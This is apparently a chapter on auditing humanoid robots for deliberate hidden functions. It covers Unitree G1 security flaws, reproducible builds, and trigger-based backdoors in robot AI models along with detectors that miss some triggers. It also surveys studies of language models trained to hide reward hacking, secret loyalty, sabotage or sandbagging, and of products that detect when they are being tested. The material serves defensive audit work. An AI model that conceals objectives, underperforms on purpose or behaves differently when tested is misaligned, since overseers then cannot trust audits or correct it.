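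The researchers warned that an infected robot could search for others within Bluetooth range and take them over automatically. If one of fifty robots in a warehouse were infected, and each infected robot took over one more every ten minutes, the number infected would double each time and reach all fifty within an hour. Robots in separate homes would mostly be out of reach unless someone moved an infected one close to them. The demonstration that Makris described to IEEE Spectrum only restarted a robot, so it gives little evidence of how well an infection would spread in practice.

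Unitree handled this report badly. According to the timeline in AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the researchers first contacted the company on 14 May and heard in July that a fix might take years. IEEE Spectrum reports that Unitree then stopped answering them. Nine days after they went public, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon, but on 7 October AHA! confirmed that recent updates did not repair the flaw it had listed. A year later, Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* cited a Tech Times report that independent researchers had still not documented a public patch. This evidence is second-hand, and an undocumented patch could exist. An auditor can test a given robot to find out whether it still has the flaw.

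Other researchers soon found more flaws. In the abstract of a talk for the German hackers' association CCC, one team reports that a flaw in the cloud management service let it take over any G1 connected to the internet. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes a weakness in how Unitree encrypted its firmware updates, which could let an outsider alter an update without the robot rejecting it. The attacker would still need a way to get the altered file onto the robot. The entry covers all the models Unitree was selling in February 2026.

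### Laflamme's two flaws

*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes two more ways to take full control of a G1, which the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed in August 2026 after about three months of work. One goes through the robot's chatbot program and requires access to its local network. The other begins over Bluetooth and relied on Unitree's cloud service, which would unlock a robot's key for anyone with a customer account, without checking that they owned the robot.

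The missing ownership check was on Unitree's server, so an auditor who read only the firmware would not have found it. An audit also has to cover the phone app and the cloud service. This is legally difficult because buying a robot does not give the buyer the right to test the maker's servers.

Unitree responded much better this time. It added the ownership check within about two months of the report and paid Laflamme $5,000. He called the cooperation close to ideal. Faults in the robot's own Bluetooth software take longer to repair. When Laflamme published on 27 August, owners could still recover their own robots' keys, and The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) found no firmware version that Unitree had confirmed as a fix for either flaw. *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists versions up to 1.5.2 as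 vulnerable to the chatbot attack.

Laflamme also showed that one G1 could attack another, but he tested this with only two robots in the same room. His work shows how much work an audit can take, since one skilled person needed three months to find serious flaws in a robot that other experts had already studied. An auditor who spends three weeks on an unfamiliar model and finds nothing should not report that the robot is secure.

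### Backdoor, flaw or routine telemetry

Each of these findings has an innocent explanation as well as a hostile one. An auditor can look for details that would be hard to explain innocently:

| Finding | Innocent explanation | What would point to intent |
|---|---|---|
| Undocumented remote access | Customer support or demonstrations | A disguised name, or access that continues after the owner switches it off |
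| One key for every robot | Cheaper production | A maker that secretly restores the key after withdrawing it |
| Regular telemetry | Maintenance and warranty claims | Extra data when the robot enters certain buildings |
| A flaw that gives full control | Hurried programming | A similar flaw that reappears after every repair |

Remote access and shared keys are common, so finding either in a robot is weak evidence of what its maker intended. Yarbo, which makes garden robots, told customers that it was reducing access shared across its fleet and testing the removal of reporting scripts and outside programs, partly because users could not clearly see where their data went. This supports Unitree's claim that remote access is a common feature, though it can still be dangerous.

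Suppose an auditor starts with a 5% suspicion that a maker has planted a backdoor. If 60% of makers with a backdoor use a shared key, and so do 40% of makers without one, finding a shared key raises the suspicion to only about 7%:

0.05 × 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.4) ≈ 0.07

Now suppose the auditor finds code that stops a program whenever test equipment is present. If 20% of makers with a backdoor have such code but only 0.1% of other makers do, the probability of a backdoor rises to about 91%. The percentages are invented, but they show why an auditor should look for signs of concealment and not just count flaws.

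Even a long search may not show whether a flaw was deliberate, because a skilled attacker would make a backdoor look like an ordinary mistake so that the maker could deny intent. The best evidence of intent would be internal messages or a record of who added the code and why, but someone auditing finished robots has neither.

A vulnerability may put an operator in the same immediate danger whether it is deliberate or accidental. Makris asked whether Unitree was introducing such vulnerabilities on purpose or through sloppy development, and concluded that "both answers are equally bad". An accidental flaw can even be worse, because anyone who discovers it can use it, whereas a well-protected backdoor might let in only the person who built it.

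Intent matters more when the auditor recommends a remedy. A careless maker can fix a flaw with an update, but a dishonest maker can use the same update to hide the backdoor somewhere else, so the operator would have to block the connection or stop using the robot. The auditor should therefore report what the function allows, who can use it and whether the owner can turn it off, and separately state how strong the evidence of intent is.

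### An audit with the maker's help: the Huawei centre

The United Kingdom spent years examining equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, with far more access than any buyer of a Unitree robot has. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury in 2010 to examine the company's equipment for British telephone and internet networks. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the analysts there held British security clearances, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre guided their technical work. The analysts could read Huawei's source code, the human-readable text from which the company produces its software. From 2014, an oversight board led by a senior British intelligence official reported on the centre every year.

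The analysts had trouble proving that the code they read was the code running in British networks. A build uses a program called a compiler to turn source code into machine code. When the centre tried to repeat Huawei's builds, the results did not match the software Huawei delivered. The differences might have been harmless, but the analysts could not rule out that the delivered version contained something extra.

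Huawei and the centre then worked on this problem for four products. In its 2019 report, the oversight board said that the centre could repeatedly build only one of them from source and match the version Huawei distributed. British operators had not yet installed that version, so more than eight years after the centre opened, its analysts could not link the code they had inspected to the equipment in use.

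The board's early reports were reassuring, but in 2018 and again in 2019 it said it could give only limited assurance that the risks to national security were under control. It described serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering. In one mobile network product, for example, the analysts found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions. A technician who fixed a flaw in one copy could easily miss the others.

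The National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that interference by the Chinese state had caused the defects. The centre had thus made progress on whether the defects were deliberate, a question that outside researchers could not settle for Unitree. The board still treated the defects as a risk, since an attacker could exploit an accidental flaw.

A similar centre for humanoids would be expensive, and it would have to examine software that changes more often than a telephone exchange's. Its staff might also lose their independence from the company that paid them, though the Huawei board's critical reports suggest that independent supervision can limit this. Source access is still worth requesting, because an analyst can understand the original code, with its names and comments, much faster than code reconstructed from machine code.

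### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it with the same source code, tools and settings gets a bit-for-bit identical file. If every Huawei product's build had been reproducible, the centre could have compiled the code it had read and compared the result with the software in British equipment.

Ordinary builds often fail this test for trivial reasons. A compiler may write the current time into the file, or combine the file's parts in a different order on another computer. Two builds of the same code then have different hashes, and an auditor can't easily tell whether the cause is harmless or malicious. The maker has to prevent these variations by keeping the recorded time and the order of the parts constant, and by listing the exact version of every tool. This is practical on a large scale, since Debian, a free operating system based on Linux, has done it for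 the large majority of its software packages.

The maker would give the auditor the source code and build instructions for one firmware version. The auditor would read the code, build it on a separate computer and hash the result, then copy the firmware from robots bought anonymously and hash that too. Serial numbers, individual keys and the maker's digital signature will legitimately differ from the auditor's build, so the auditor would have to check them separately. If everything else matches, the robots contain the program that the auditor built. A match applies to only one version, but the next audit can concentrate on the source code that has changed.

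An auditor can use part of this method without the maker's help. The G1 runs Linux, whose licence entitles people who receive a copy to its source code. The auditor can try to rebuild Linux from that source, then spend the remaining time on the maker's private programs.

A matching build doesn't show that the source code is safe, since a backdoor written into the source would appear in both copies. A compiler could also insert a backdoor into a program whose source code is clean, as the computer scientist Ken Thompson explained in a 1984 lecture. Auditors can make this attack much harder by checking the compiler against another one from an unrelated developer. Radio chips and motor controllers often contain firmware from suppliers who won't release their source code, so those parts would remain unverified. The robot's AI model would also remain unverified, because its weights (the numbers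 that make it up) come from training and not from source code.

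## Examining the AI model that drives the robot

The code that runs a robot's AI model mostly multiplies and adds numbers, so a harmless robot and a dangerous one can use the same code and differ only in the model's weights. The weights can therefore contain a hidden function even if the chips match their design files and the firmware matches its source code.

Suppose an artificial neuron, one unit of a network, becomes active when 0.6a + 0.6b − 1 is greater than zero. Here a is 1 if a red cup is in view, b is 1 if someone nearby is wearing a blue hat, and each is 0 otherwise. One object alone gives −0.4 and both together give 0.2, so the neuron responds only to the combination. This trigger is easy to read because a and b are labelled, but a real model has no such labels, and a single weight can contribute to many behaviours. OpenVLA, a robot model that researchers often use because its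 weights are public, has 7 billion weights, so reading them all at one per second would take more than 220 years and explain almost nothing.

Ordinary testing can completely miss a hidden trigger. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo et al., 2026) tested copies of OpenVLA that contained such triggers. The copies completed 93% to 99% of their simulated tasks when the trigger was absent and none when it was present. The tampering was easier to detect on a physical arm running another model, π0.5. An unaltered version moved strawberries into a bowl in 26 of 30 attempts, while the altered one managed 17 even without the trigger. An auditor with a clean version for comparison might have noticed the difference, but auditors of finished robots rarely have one.

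### What each level of access allows

| Access | What the auditor can learn | If the model runs in the maker's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the robot | What it did in the situations that arose | Available to anyone with a robot |
| Querying the model | How it responds to chosen images and instructions | Slow through the robot, fast only if the maker agrees |
| Holding the weights | What happens inside the model during a run, and how further training changes it | Only if the maker agrees |
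| Holding the training data | Whether any examples teach a hidden function | Only if the maker agrees |

Querying the model is much faster than watching the robot because nothing has to move. At ten queries a second, an auditor could try 10 million combinations of an object and a spoken word in under twelve days. If the object also had to be in one particular position out of a hundred, the search would take more than three years. Real triggers may be easier to find, since one that Fu and colleagues tested kept working when they changed its appearance, size and position.

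To find out where the model runs, the auditor can disconnect the robot from every network and see which tasks it can still do. A task that stops working probably depends on the cloud. If the model runs on the robot, the auditor can usually copy the weights along with the firmware, unless encryption prevents it. If the model runs in the cloud, an auditor without the maker's help can realistically only watch the robot and query the model slowly, by putting real objects in front of the cameras perhaps a few times a minute. The maker can see these tests arriving.

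Training data can reveal behavior that is very hard to find by querying the model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained language models to be secretly loyal to one politician. They then had another AI model rate random samples of 100 training conversations for anything concerning. It picked out examples that taught the loyalty even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than when they made up more. At 3%, a sample of 100 would contain no such examples about 4% of the time. At one in a thousand, it would contain none about 90% of the time, so an auditor who has the data should screen all of it.

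Screening a robot's training data would be harder than screening text. Harmful advice is often recognizable when read, but a recording of an arm carrying a cup to the wrong table looks harmless. The maker could also remove incriminating recordings before handing over the rest. To check that the data produced the weights, the auditor would have to repeat the training, which is expensive and rarely produces exactly the same weights.

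### Detecting hidden triggers in robot models

Several research groups showed in 2025 and 2026 that someone who controls part of a vision-language-action model's training can plant a hidden trigger in the model. Other researchers have since tried to detect such triggers by monitoring the model while it runs.

Fu and colleagues first run the model on tasks without a trigger. They record how uncertain it is about each patch of the camera image at each layer, or stage, of the network, and use these records to set an alarm threshold. In their experiments, a trigger made the uncertainty almost uniform across the image. When the alarm goes off, the software covers small areas, up to about 6% of the image, until the readings return to normal. It then paints over the covered area so the robot can continue its task.

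The method detected the trigger in 1,989 of 2,000 runs with one kind of trigger and in all 2,000 with another. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs of each altered model. Two simpler defences, compressing the images and adding noise to them, left both triggers fully effective. On the physical arm, the trigger cut success to one attempt in 30 on each of two tasks. The method raised this to 15 in 30 on one task and 24 in 30 on the other.

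These results did not carry over to other triggers. *TMT* (2026) introduces a different detector, which learns what the network's inputs normally look like and how they change from one layer to the next. Its developers fitted it to clean runs of three tasks and tested it on seven others, using a later version of OpenVLA. They ran TrustVLA on the same tasks:

| What the trigger makes the robot do | TMT: caught | TMT: false alarms | TrustVLA: caught | TrustVLA: false alarms |
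|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail at its task | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Pursue a different goal | 83.4% | 8.6% | 18% | 50.9% |
| Open its gripper | 73.6% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

A robot that pursues a different goal is hard to catch because it still approaches an object, grips it and puts it down, and each of these movements can look normal. TrustVLA was also at a disadvantage with the gripper trigger, which combines a word with a mark in the image, because Fu and colleagues designed TrustVLA for visual triggers only. The exact gap between the two detectors is uncertain because *TMT* adapted the rival methods itself and calls the comparison post hoc, but the drop in TrustVLA's performance is too large to ignore.

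TMT's scores on new tasks depend on a trigger having already gone off during a familiar task, because the detector uses that event to choose which layer to monitor. Without the part that monitors this layer, it caught only 15% of runs with the gripper trigger. An auditor examining a model before anything has gone wrong would not have such an event to use. TMT made no mistakes on two new tasks with a physical arm, but a much simpler method made none either, so that test may have been easy.

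Both detectors respond only when the trigger appears, so neither will raise a justified alarm if the auditor never shows the robot the right object. They are therefore better suited to monitoring a fleet than to approving a robot before sale. In a fleet, however, even a low rate of false alarms is a problem. If 10,000 robots each do 100 tasks a day, a rate of 8.6% means 86,000 false alarms daily. Fu and colleagues' detector raised no false alarms in 2,000 runs, but that result is compatible with a true rate of 0.15%, or 1,500 a day.

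Removing a trigger is easier once someone has found it. In a preliminary test, the developers of TMT trained altered models to act the same way with and without the trigger. The success rate with the trigger present rose from almost zero to between 92% and 96%, and ordinary performance changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. This training needs images that contain the trigger, so it doesn't help when nobody knows what the trigger is. Further training on ordinary tasks is no substitute, because one of the triggers Fu and colleagues tested survived it.

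### Auditing language models for hidden objectives

Researchers have more experience searching for hidden aims in language models. In March 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published a test in which four teams examined a model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to get high scores in ways its developers did not want (reward hacking) and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Lamerton and Roger note that the teams had different levels of access. Tools that examine the model's internals could recover the objective, but asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

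Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but four teams auditing one model is a small sample. AI agents can repeat such an audit many times. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the same problem in 13% of attempts. When researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

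Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much larger test, with 56 language models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58% with the best additional tool. Its average across tools was only 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the strongest training against confessing.

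Access to the models' internals helped less than one might expect. The best tool worked without it, using a second AI model to write many different openings for the audited model to continue. One tool meant to make the models more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%, because the models reported faults they did not have and the agent pursued these false leads.

Audits work better on models that don't conceal their behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic but did not train them to conceal it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and did not flag either of two harmless models. The loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's models was far harder to detect. Auditors who could only query the models found it in 0% of attempts unless they knew which politician the model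 favoured, and even then no technique succeeded in more than 17% of attempts. This suggests that auditors checking whether a robot fleet secretly obeys its maker should list the likely beneficiaries and test for loyalty to each.

False accusations are also common. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran an experiment in which two of five models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) reports that the auditors had 160 person-hours and could study the models' answers and internal activity. They classified only one model correctly and accused all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Anthropic's 2025 test included no harmless models, so it couldn't reveal false accusations.

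*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) found something similar in an ordinary model with no planted behaviour. When the prompt did not let the model deny having a goal, an AI auditor correctly concluded in only 8% of cases that there was nothing to find. The auditor usually described an invented aim of keeping users engaged. With two other prompts, it was right about half the time.

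In the British test, training on a single correct answer brought back the full ability of every model that had been hiding it. An auditor who suspects that a robot's model is hiding a skill, such as opening a certain lock, may be able to use the same method by training a copy on one demonstration and checking whether it suddenly performs well. Harmless models in the test sometimes improved too, so a jump in performance shows what the robot could do but doesn't prove that anyone hid the skill.

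### Why success on text may not carry over to movement

All of these audits examined models that answer in words. A vision-language-action model that outputs only movements can't answer questions about its aims, so the auditor loses the easiest source of evidence. The best tools in Sheshadri and colleagues' test also depend on text. One of their models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally, and chatting with it rarely revealed this. When a tool had the model write the user's side of the conversation, it generated users who said they worked for Anthropic. With this tool, the auditing agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The technique has no obvious equivalent for a model that outputs only movements.

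Movements are also harder to interpret than sentences. A robot that reaches for a knife may be setting the table or getting a weapon, and the auditor may have to watch the whole task to tell. An AI agent can read thousands of written answers in the time a robot needs for a few such tasks. Simulation reduces the delay, but a simulated kitchen may not contain the object that triggers the hidden function.

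Results don't carry over reliably even between language models. Sheshadri and colleagues' best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but on the hardest models, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Both groups of models started from the same network and had the same 14 behaviours, so they differed only in their training. The difference between a model that produces text and one that produces movement is much larger.

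The methods apply more directly to a robot that uses a language model as its planner. The auditor can question the planner and read its plans, then separately examine the model that produces the movements. But finding no problems in the planner does little to rule out a trigger in the movement model, which receives the camera images itself.

### Looking inside a robot model

Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal activity. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to apply interpretability methods developed for language models to large robot models. It covers OpenVLA and π0, which has 3 billion weights.

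Each neuron the researchers examined adds a fixed list of numbers to the network's running calculation. They converted each list into the words or other tokens it made most likely, and counted a neuron as interpretable if at least four of its top 30 tokens shared a pattern. For example, one neuron's top tokens in the image-and-text model underlying π0 included "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys". They checked ten neurons per layer in that model and in π0, and found patterns at similar rates in both. Training a model to output only movements had therefore not erased the concepts it had learned from text and images. Movement tokens appeared in every layer but were most common in the last.

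The team then tested whether these concepts affected the robot's behavior. They picked groups of neurons associated with words such as "fast" or "slow" and held them at a fixed level while the model ran, which required no retraining. In ten simulated tasks, OpenVLA's arm moved about 28% further on average when they fixed the "fast" group than when they fixed the "slow" group.

Results on a physical arm were mixed. In ten attempts at putting a toy penguin in a basket, activating "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, but activating "high" neurons changed little. In the speed test, only the "slow" neurons had the intended effect. The arm carried out only the unmodified model's movements in that test, and the researchers calculated how far it would have moved under each alteration. Even so, activating the neurons worked better than adding the corresponding word to the instruction.

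This is far from enough to certify a model. Häon and colleagues showed that some neurons influence speed and height in pick-and-place tasks. To certify a robot, an auditor would have to show that no combination of neurons causes harm in any situation the robot may meet. The researchers also warn that a neuron's meaning can shift between models and tasks, and that one group of neurons may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". They analyze neurons one at a time, so they could miss a concept spread over many neurons, and someone hiding a trigger would have a reason to spread it out.

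Later work has added detail without closing this gap. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that researchers who extract concepts from several robot models get a separate set for each, which makes the sets difficult to compare. An auditor who has spent months on one maker's model may have to start again with the next. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026) stated that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had systematically traced how these models process different changes to an instruction. An auditor would need at least that tracing to understand how a single word could set off a hidden function.

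### How the examination fails

The model that the maker gives the auditor may differ from the one in the robots. This can happen honestly, for instance when engineers shrink the model to fit the onboard computer or train it further after the auditor gets a copy. A dishonest maker could also send an altered version to only one customer. If the model runs on the robot, the auditor can buy units anonymously, hash their weights, and compare the results with the hash of the supplied file. The auditor can't hash a model that runs in the cloud, so the maker would have to provide cryptographic proof of which model is running. Without that proof, the auditor can send the same images to both models and compare the movements they produce. A clear difference may reveal that the models are not the same, but matching movements don't rule out hidden behavior triggered by something that wasn't in the images.

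An auditor can also miss a trigger by searching for the wrong kind. TrustVLA caught almost every trigger in its developers' tests but less than 1% of runs with the gripper trigger. Neither detector's main tests included a trigger that depends on a sequence of events, such as a door opening twice. To measure which kinds their methods miss, an auditor who has the model's weights can ask an independent laboratory to prepare copies with several kinds of trigger, mix them with clean copies, and see how many of each kind the methods detect. The results apply only to the kinds tested, but they are more useful than a single overall score.

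The most tempting mistake is to treat a clean result as proof of safety. Suppose an auditor starts with a 5% suspicion that a model has a hidden function and uses a method that finds 22.2% of them, the average on Sheshadri and colleagues' hardest models. If the method never raises false alarms and finds nothing, the remaining suspicion is:

0.05 × 0.778 / (0.05 × 0.778 + 0.95) ≈ 0.039

The audit has reduced the estimated probability that the model has a hidden function from 5% to 3.9%. A method that found 90% of hidden functions would have reduced it to about 0.5%, but nobody has demonstrated that detection rate for unknown triggers in a robot model. The auditor should therefore report the exact model examined, the kinds of trigger tested and the detection rate for each, and should not claim that the model has no hidden functions.

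## Testing what the robot does

Since examining the weights leaves most of a robot model's behaviour unexplained, an auditor also has to run the robot and record what it does. A trial tests the chips, firmware, AI model and cloud service together, as customers will use them. One bad run can prove that a robot is dangerous, but showing that it is safe takes far more hours of testing than most laboratories can manage. Even those hours provide little evidence of safety if the software can tell when it is being tested.

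### Simulation, laboratory and supervised use

In a simulation, the robot's AI model controls a virtual body, and a computer calculates what the robot's cameras would see and how its body would move. Simulation is the best place to search for dangerous situations because a thousand copies running at ten times normal speed produce 240,000 robot-hours a day, and their mistakes injure nobody. But a simulation contains only what somebody programmed into it, and simulators often handle soft, wet or cluttered things badly. The auditor also needs a copy of the AI model, and usually can't include the robot's radios or the maker's servers in the simulation.

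A laboratory trial uses the real machine. Technicians can push the robot, cut its network connection, measure how hard its arm strikes a sensor, and repeat the same trial fifty times. They can also check whether a problem found in simulation occurs with the real robot. If a virtual robot walked into a glass door in 30 of 100 runs, they can test the real one at a real door twenty times. These trials are slow, though, and a bare test hall doesn't look much like a kitchen.

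In supervised use, the robot does its job in a hotel or warehouse while an attendant holds a stop button. This exposes it to situations nobody thought to simulate, such as a guest hanging a coat over the cameras. But if the attendant stops the robot a metre from a toddler, nobody learns whether it would have stopped by itself. The auditor should therefore count each intervention as a failure unless a replay in the laboratory shows otherwise.

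### What safety standards test

Laboratories usually take their test procedures from safety standards, which deal with physical hazards. ISO/TS 15066, for example, limits how hard a robot arm may strike or squeeze each part of a person's body, and ISO 10218 requires ways to stop the arm.

A robot that has to balance is harder to stop safely. When someone cuts the power to an arm bolted to the floor, its brakes hold it in place, but a humanoid without power falls over. If the centre of mass of a 35-kilogram Unitree G1 drops by 55 centimetres, the fall releases about 190 joules, nearly three times the robot's kinetic energy at full speed. An emergency stop could therefore do more harm than the collision it was meant to prevent.

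ISO, the international standards body, began work on a new standard, ISO 25785-1, to fill this gap. According to the proposal, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial sites.

The new standard would apply to industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, however many legs, wheels or arms they have. ISO limits it to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely. The standard would therefore not cover a humanoid that greets visitors in a showroom or one that a remote worker steers the whole time, although both uses are common today.

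In June 2026, ISO 25785-1 was still a draft at the committee stage and under consultation, so its requirements could still change. In ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, Carole Franklin of the American automation association A3 said that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it and hoped to publish it around May 2028. The showroom robot would come under ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition is due for replacement. ISO (2024) finished collecting comments on the new version in November 2024 but had not published it by April 2026.

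None of this work deals with what a robot is for or whom it obeys. The draft of ISO 25785-1 covers intended use and misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. A robot could pass every test of falling and stopping and still send recordings to a stranger. A stop-button test shows that the robot stops, but not whether somebody else can start it again. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 covers cybersecurity only where a flaw could affect physical safety.

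China may go further. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) describes a plan for compulsory rules on privacy, accountability and emotional dependence, and for a tamper-proof identifier for every humanoid. In December 2026 the industry ministry was only asking for comments on whether to develop the standard, and the reported contents don't include a search for hidden functions.

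### How many clean hours are enough

Suppose serious events happen at random at an average rate of r per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn). An auditor who wants 95% confidence sets this equal to 0.05, which gives rn = 2.996, so n hours without an event support the claim that:

r < 3/n

If ten robots run for a combined 900 hours in a month and nothing goes wrong, the auditor can claim only that serious events happen less than once every 300 hours. A fleet of 10,000 robots, each running three hours a day, could still have up to 100 serious events a day.

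To show that an event happens less than once per million hours, the auditor needs 3 million hours of operation without one. That means running 1,000 robots day and night for 125 days, with people swapping the batteries. At three hours a day, the test would take 1,000 days. The robots alone would cost $16 million at the G1's launch price. Even at one event per million hours, a fleet of 10,000 robots running three hours a day would still have about eleven events a year.

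If one serious event occurs during the trial, the auditor needs about 4.7 million hours to support the same limit. An update that changes the robot's behaviour resets the count of hours to zero. If the maker sends such an update every thirty days, 1,000 robots running continuously accumulate at most 720,000 hours on each version, and the lowest limit those hours can support is about four events per million hours. The auditor may keep the earlier hours if an update demonstrably affects only something like the menu language, but not if it installs new model weights.

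The formula also works only if the trial resembles real use. Three million hours on dry floors give almost no evidence about how the robots perform on wet ones. For a shared fault that stops the whole fleet at once, 125 days without such a fault show only that it happens on fewer than about one day in 42, however many robots took part.

Laboratories can measure minor events, such as near misses, much sooner than injuries. If an old version brushes past people once every 50 hours and a new one once every 20, a few hundred hours of testing may be enough to detect the difference. But nobody yet knows how many near misses correspond to one injury for humanoids, so counting near misses works better for comparing versions than for estimating the risk of either.

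### Searching for a trigger

The 3/n rule assumes random events, so it doesn't apply to a deliberate trigger. To look for one, the auditor can vary the test conditions. Suppose the auditor lists 20 conditions that are either present or absent, such as darkness, a uniform in view, a lost connection or a particular spoken word. These make 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At one a minute, trying them all would take about two years.

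The search is much shorter if the trigger depends on only a few of the 20 conditions. The auditor can set each condition by a coin toss in every trial. A trigger that needs m particular conditions then appears in a given trial with probability 1/2^m, whatever the other conditions are.

| Conditions the trigger needs | Random trials for a 95% chance of setting it off | Time at one a minute |
|---|---|---|
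| 2 | 11 | 11 minutes |
| 5 | 95 | about an hour and a half |
| 10 | 3,067 | about two days |
| 15 | about 98,000 | about 68 days |

A simple trigger is therefore easy to find if its conditions are on the list. But if the trigger is a certain street or one person's face that isn't on the list, testing all million combinations will miss it. Dates are easier to test if the robot accepts whatever time the auditor sets. Trying every date in the next ten years at one a minute takes about two and a half days. But a condition such as standing still for three weeks can't be tested in a one-minute trial.

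### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's cars are the best-documented case of a product that behaved differently under test. Regulators measured exhaust gases in a laboratory, with the car's wheels turning on rollers while a driver followed a published pattern of speeds. In a September 2015 notice of violation, the US Environmental Protection Agency said that Volkswagen's software detected this test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. The software ran the full emission controls during the test but reduced them in ordinary driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

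Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving three diesel cars with portable gas analysers on board (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed on the rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the portable equipment was unlikely to be at fault.

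After the road results, Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. It recalled cars in December 2014 for a software repair, but California's regulator tested repaired cars the following May and found that they still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted to the software only in September 2015, when regulators would not approve its diesel models for the next year. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

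Contag, Li and colleagues later recovered the mechanism from the code (*How They Did It*, 2017). They collected firmware from Volkswagen's maintenance website and car enthusiasts' forums. The function that recognised a test had a label suggesting it controlled engine noise. It checked the distance the car had covered since starting against up to ten stored profiles, and treated the drive as a test while the distance stayed between a profile's upper and lower curves. The team then wrote a program to search for the same function in about 900 firmware files spanning eight years, and found possible examples in more than 400.

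The team also found a much simpler trick in the firmware of a Fiat 500X. The firmware reduced the emission controls 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, while the European test took less than 20 minutes. This trick didn't use a distance profile, so a search only for Volkswagen's function would have missed it. Contag and colleagues knew before they began that Volkswagen had cheated, whereas someone auditing a robot's firmware usually has no such evidence to start from.

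A humanoid could recognise a test far more easily than a car could. It would see the laboratory through its cameras, map the empty hall with its lidar, and be able to tell from its clock that it had spent all week repeating one task. Because test standards are published, a dishonest maker could program the robot to detect the exact procedure.

### The trains that stopped in rival workshops

Volkswagen's diesel cars met emissions limits in laboratory tests but exceeded them on the road. A dispute in Poland concerns the opposite pattern, in which trains ran normally in service but failed in certain workshops.

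In 2017 the manufacturer Newag delivered eleven Impuls trains to Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional railway in south-western Poland. The railway later hired an independent workshop, SPS, to overhaul them, but by April 2022 SPS could not get the overhauled trains to start. RailTarget reports that when SPS attached a working train to a stranded one to tow it, the working train stopped too. Newag said a "safety system" was blocking the trains, but 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention one. SPS hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers.

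The researchers copied the software from the trains' computers and converted it into a form they could read. They found the locks by comparing the code of working trains with that of blocked ones, according to Gizmodo's *How a group of train hackers exposed a right to repair nightmare*. Woźniak's *Newag admits* lists several conditions that triggered the locks. Some trains locked after standing still for more than 21 days, and some when satellite positioning showed them in areas that included independent workshops. One train locked itself each year from 21 November to 1 December and again from 21 December to 1 January.

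Those dates fit a rule that the month must be at least 11 and the day at least 21. An independent workshop had planned to overhaul that train in November 2021. Whoever wrote the condition may have meant it to trigger once and overlooked that it would be met again every year.

Dragon Sector unlocked most of the trains by changing stored settings instead of the program, because a modified program would have needed new certification. The train with the calendar lock stayed unrepaired because fixing it would have required changing the program. Similarly, a robot operator who finds a hidden function might be able to prove that it exists but not be allowed to remove it.

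Newag denies installing any locks. In *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025), the company argues that it had no motive to cause breakdowns, because maintenance is only about 5% of its business, and it blames people who tampered with the trains without a licence. According to wPolityce's *Newag vs. Matysiak. Gigant zabrał głos ws. immunitetu posłanki*, Newag said in May 2026 that an expert audit it had commissioned had not confirmed that the locks existed.

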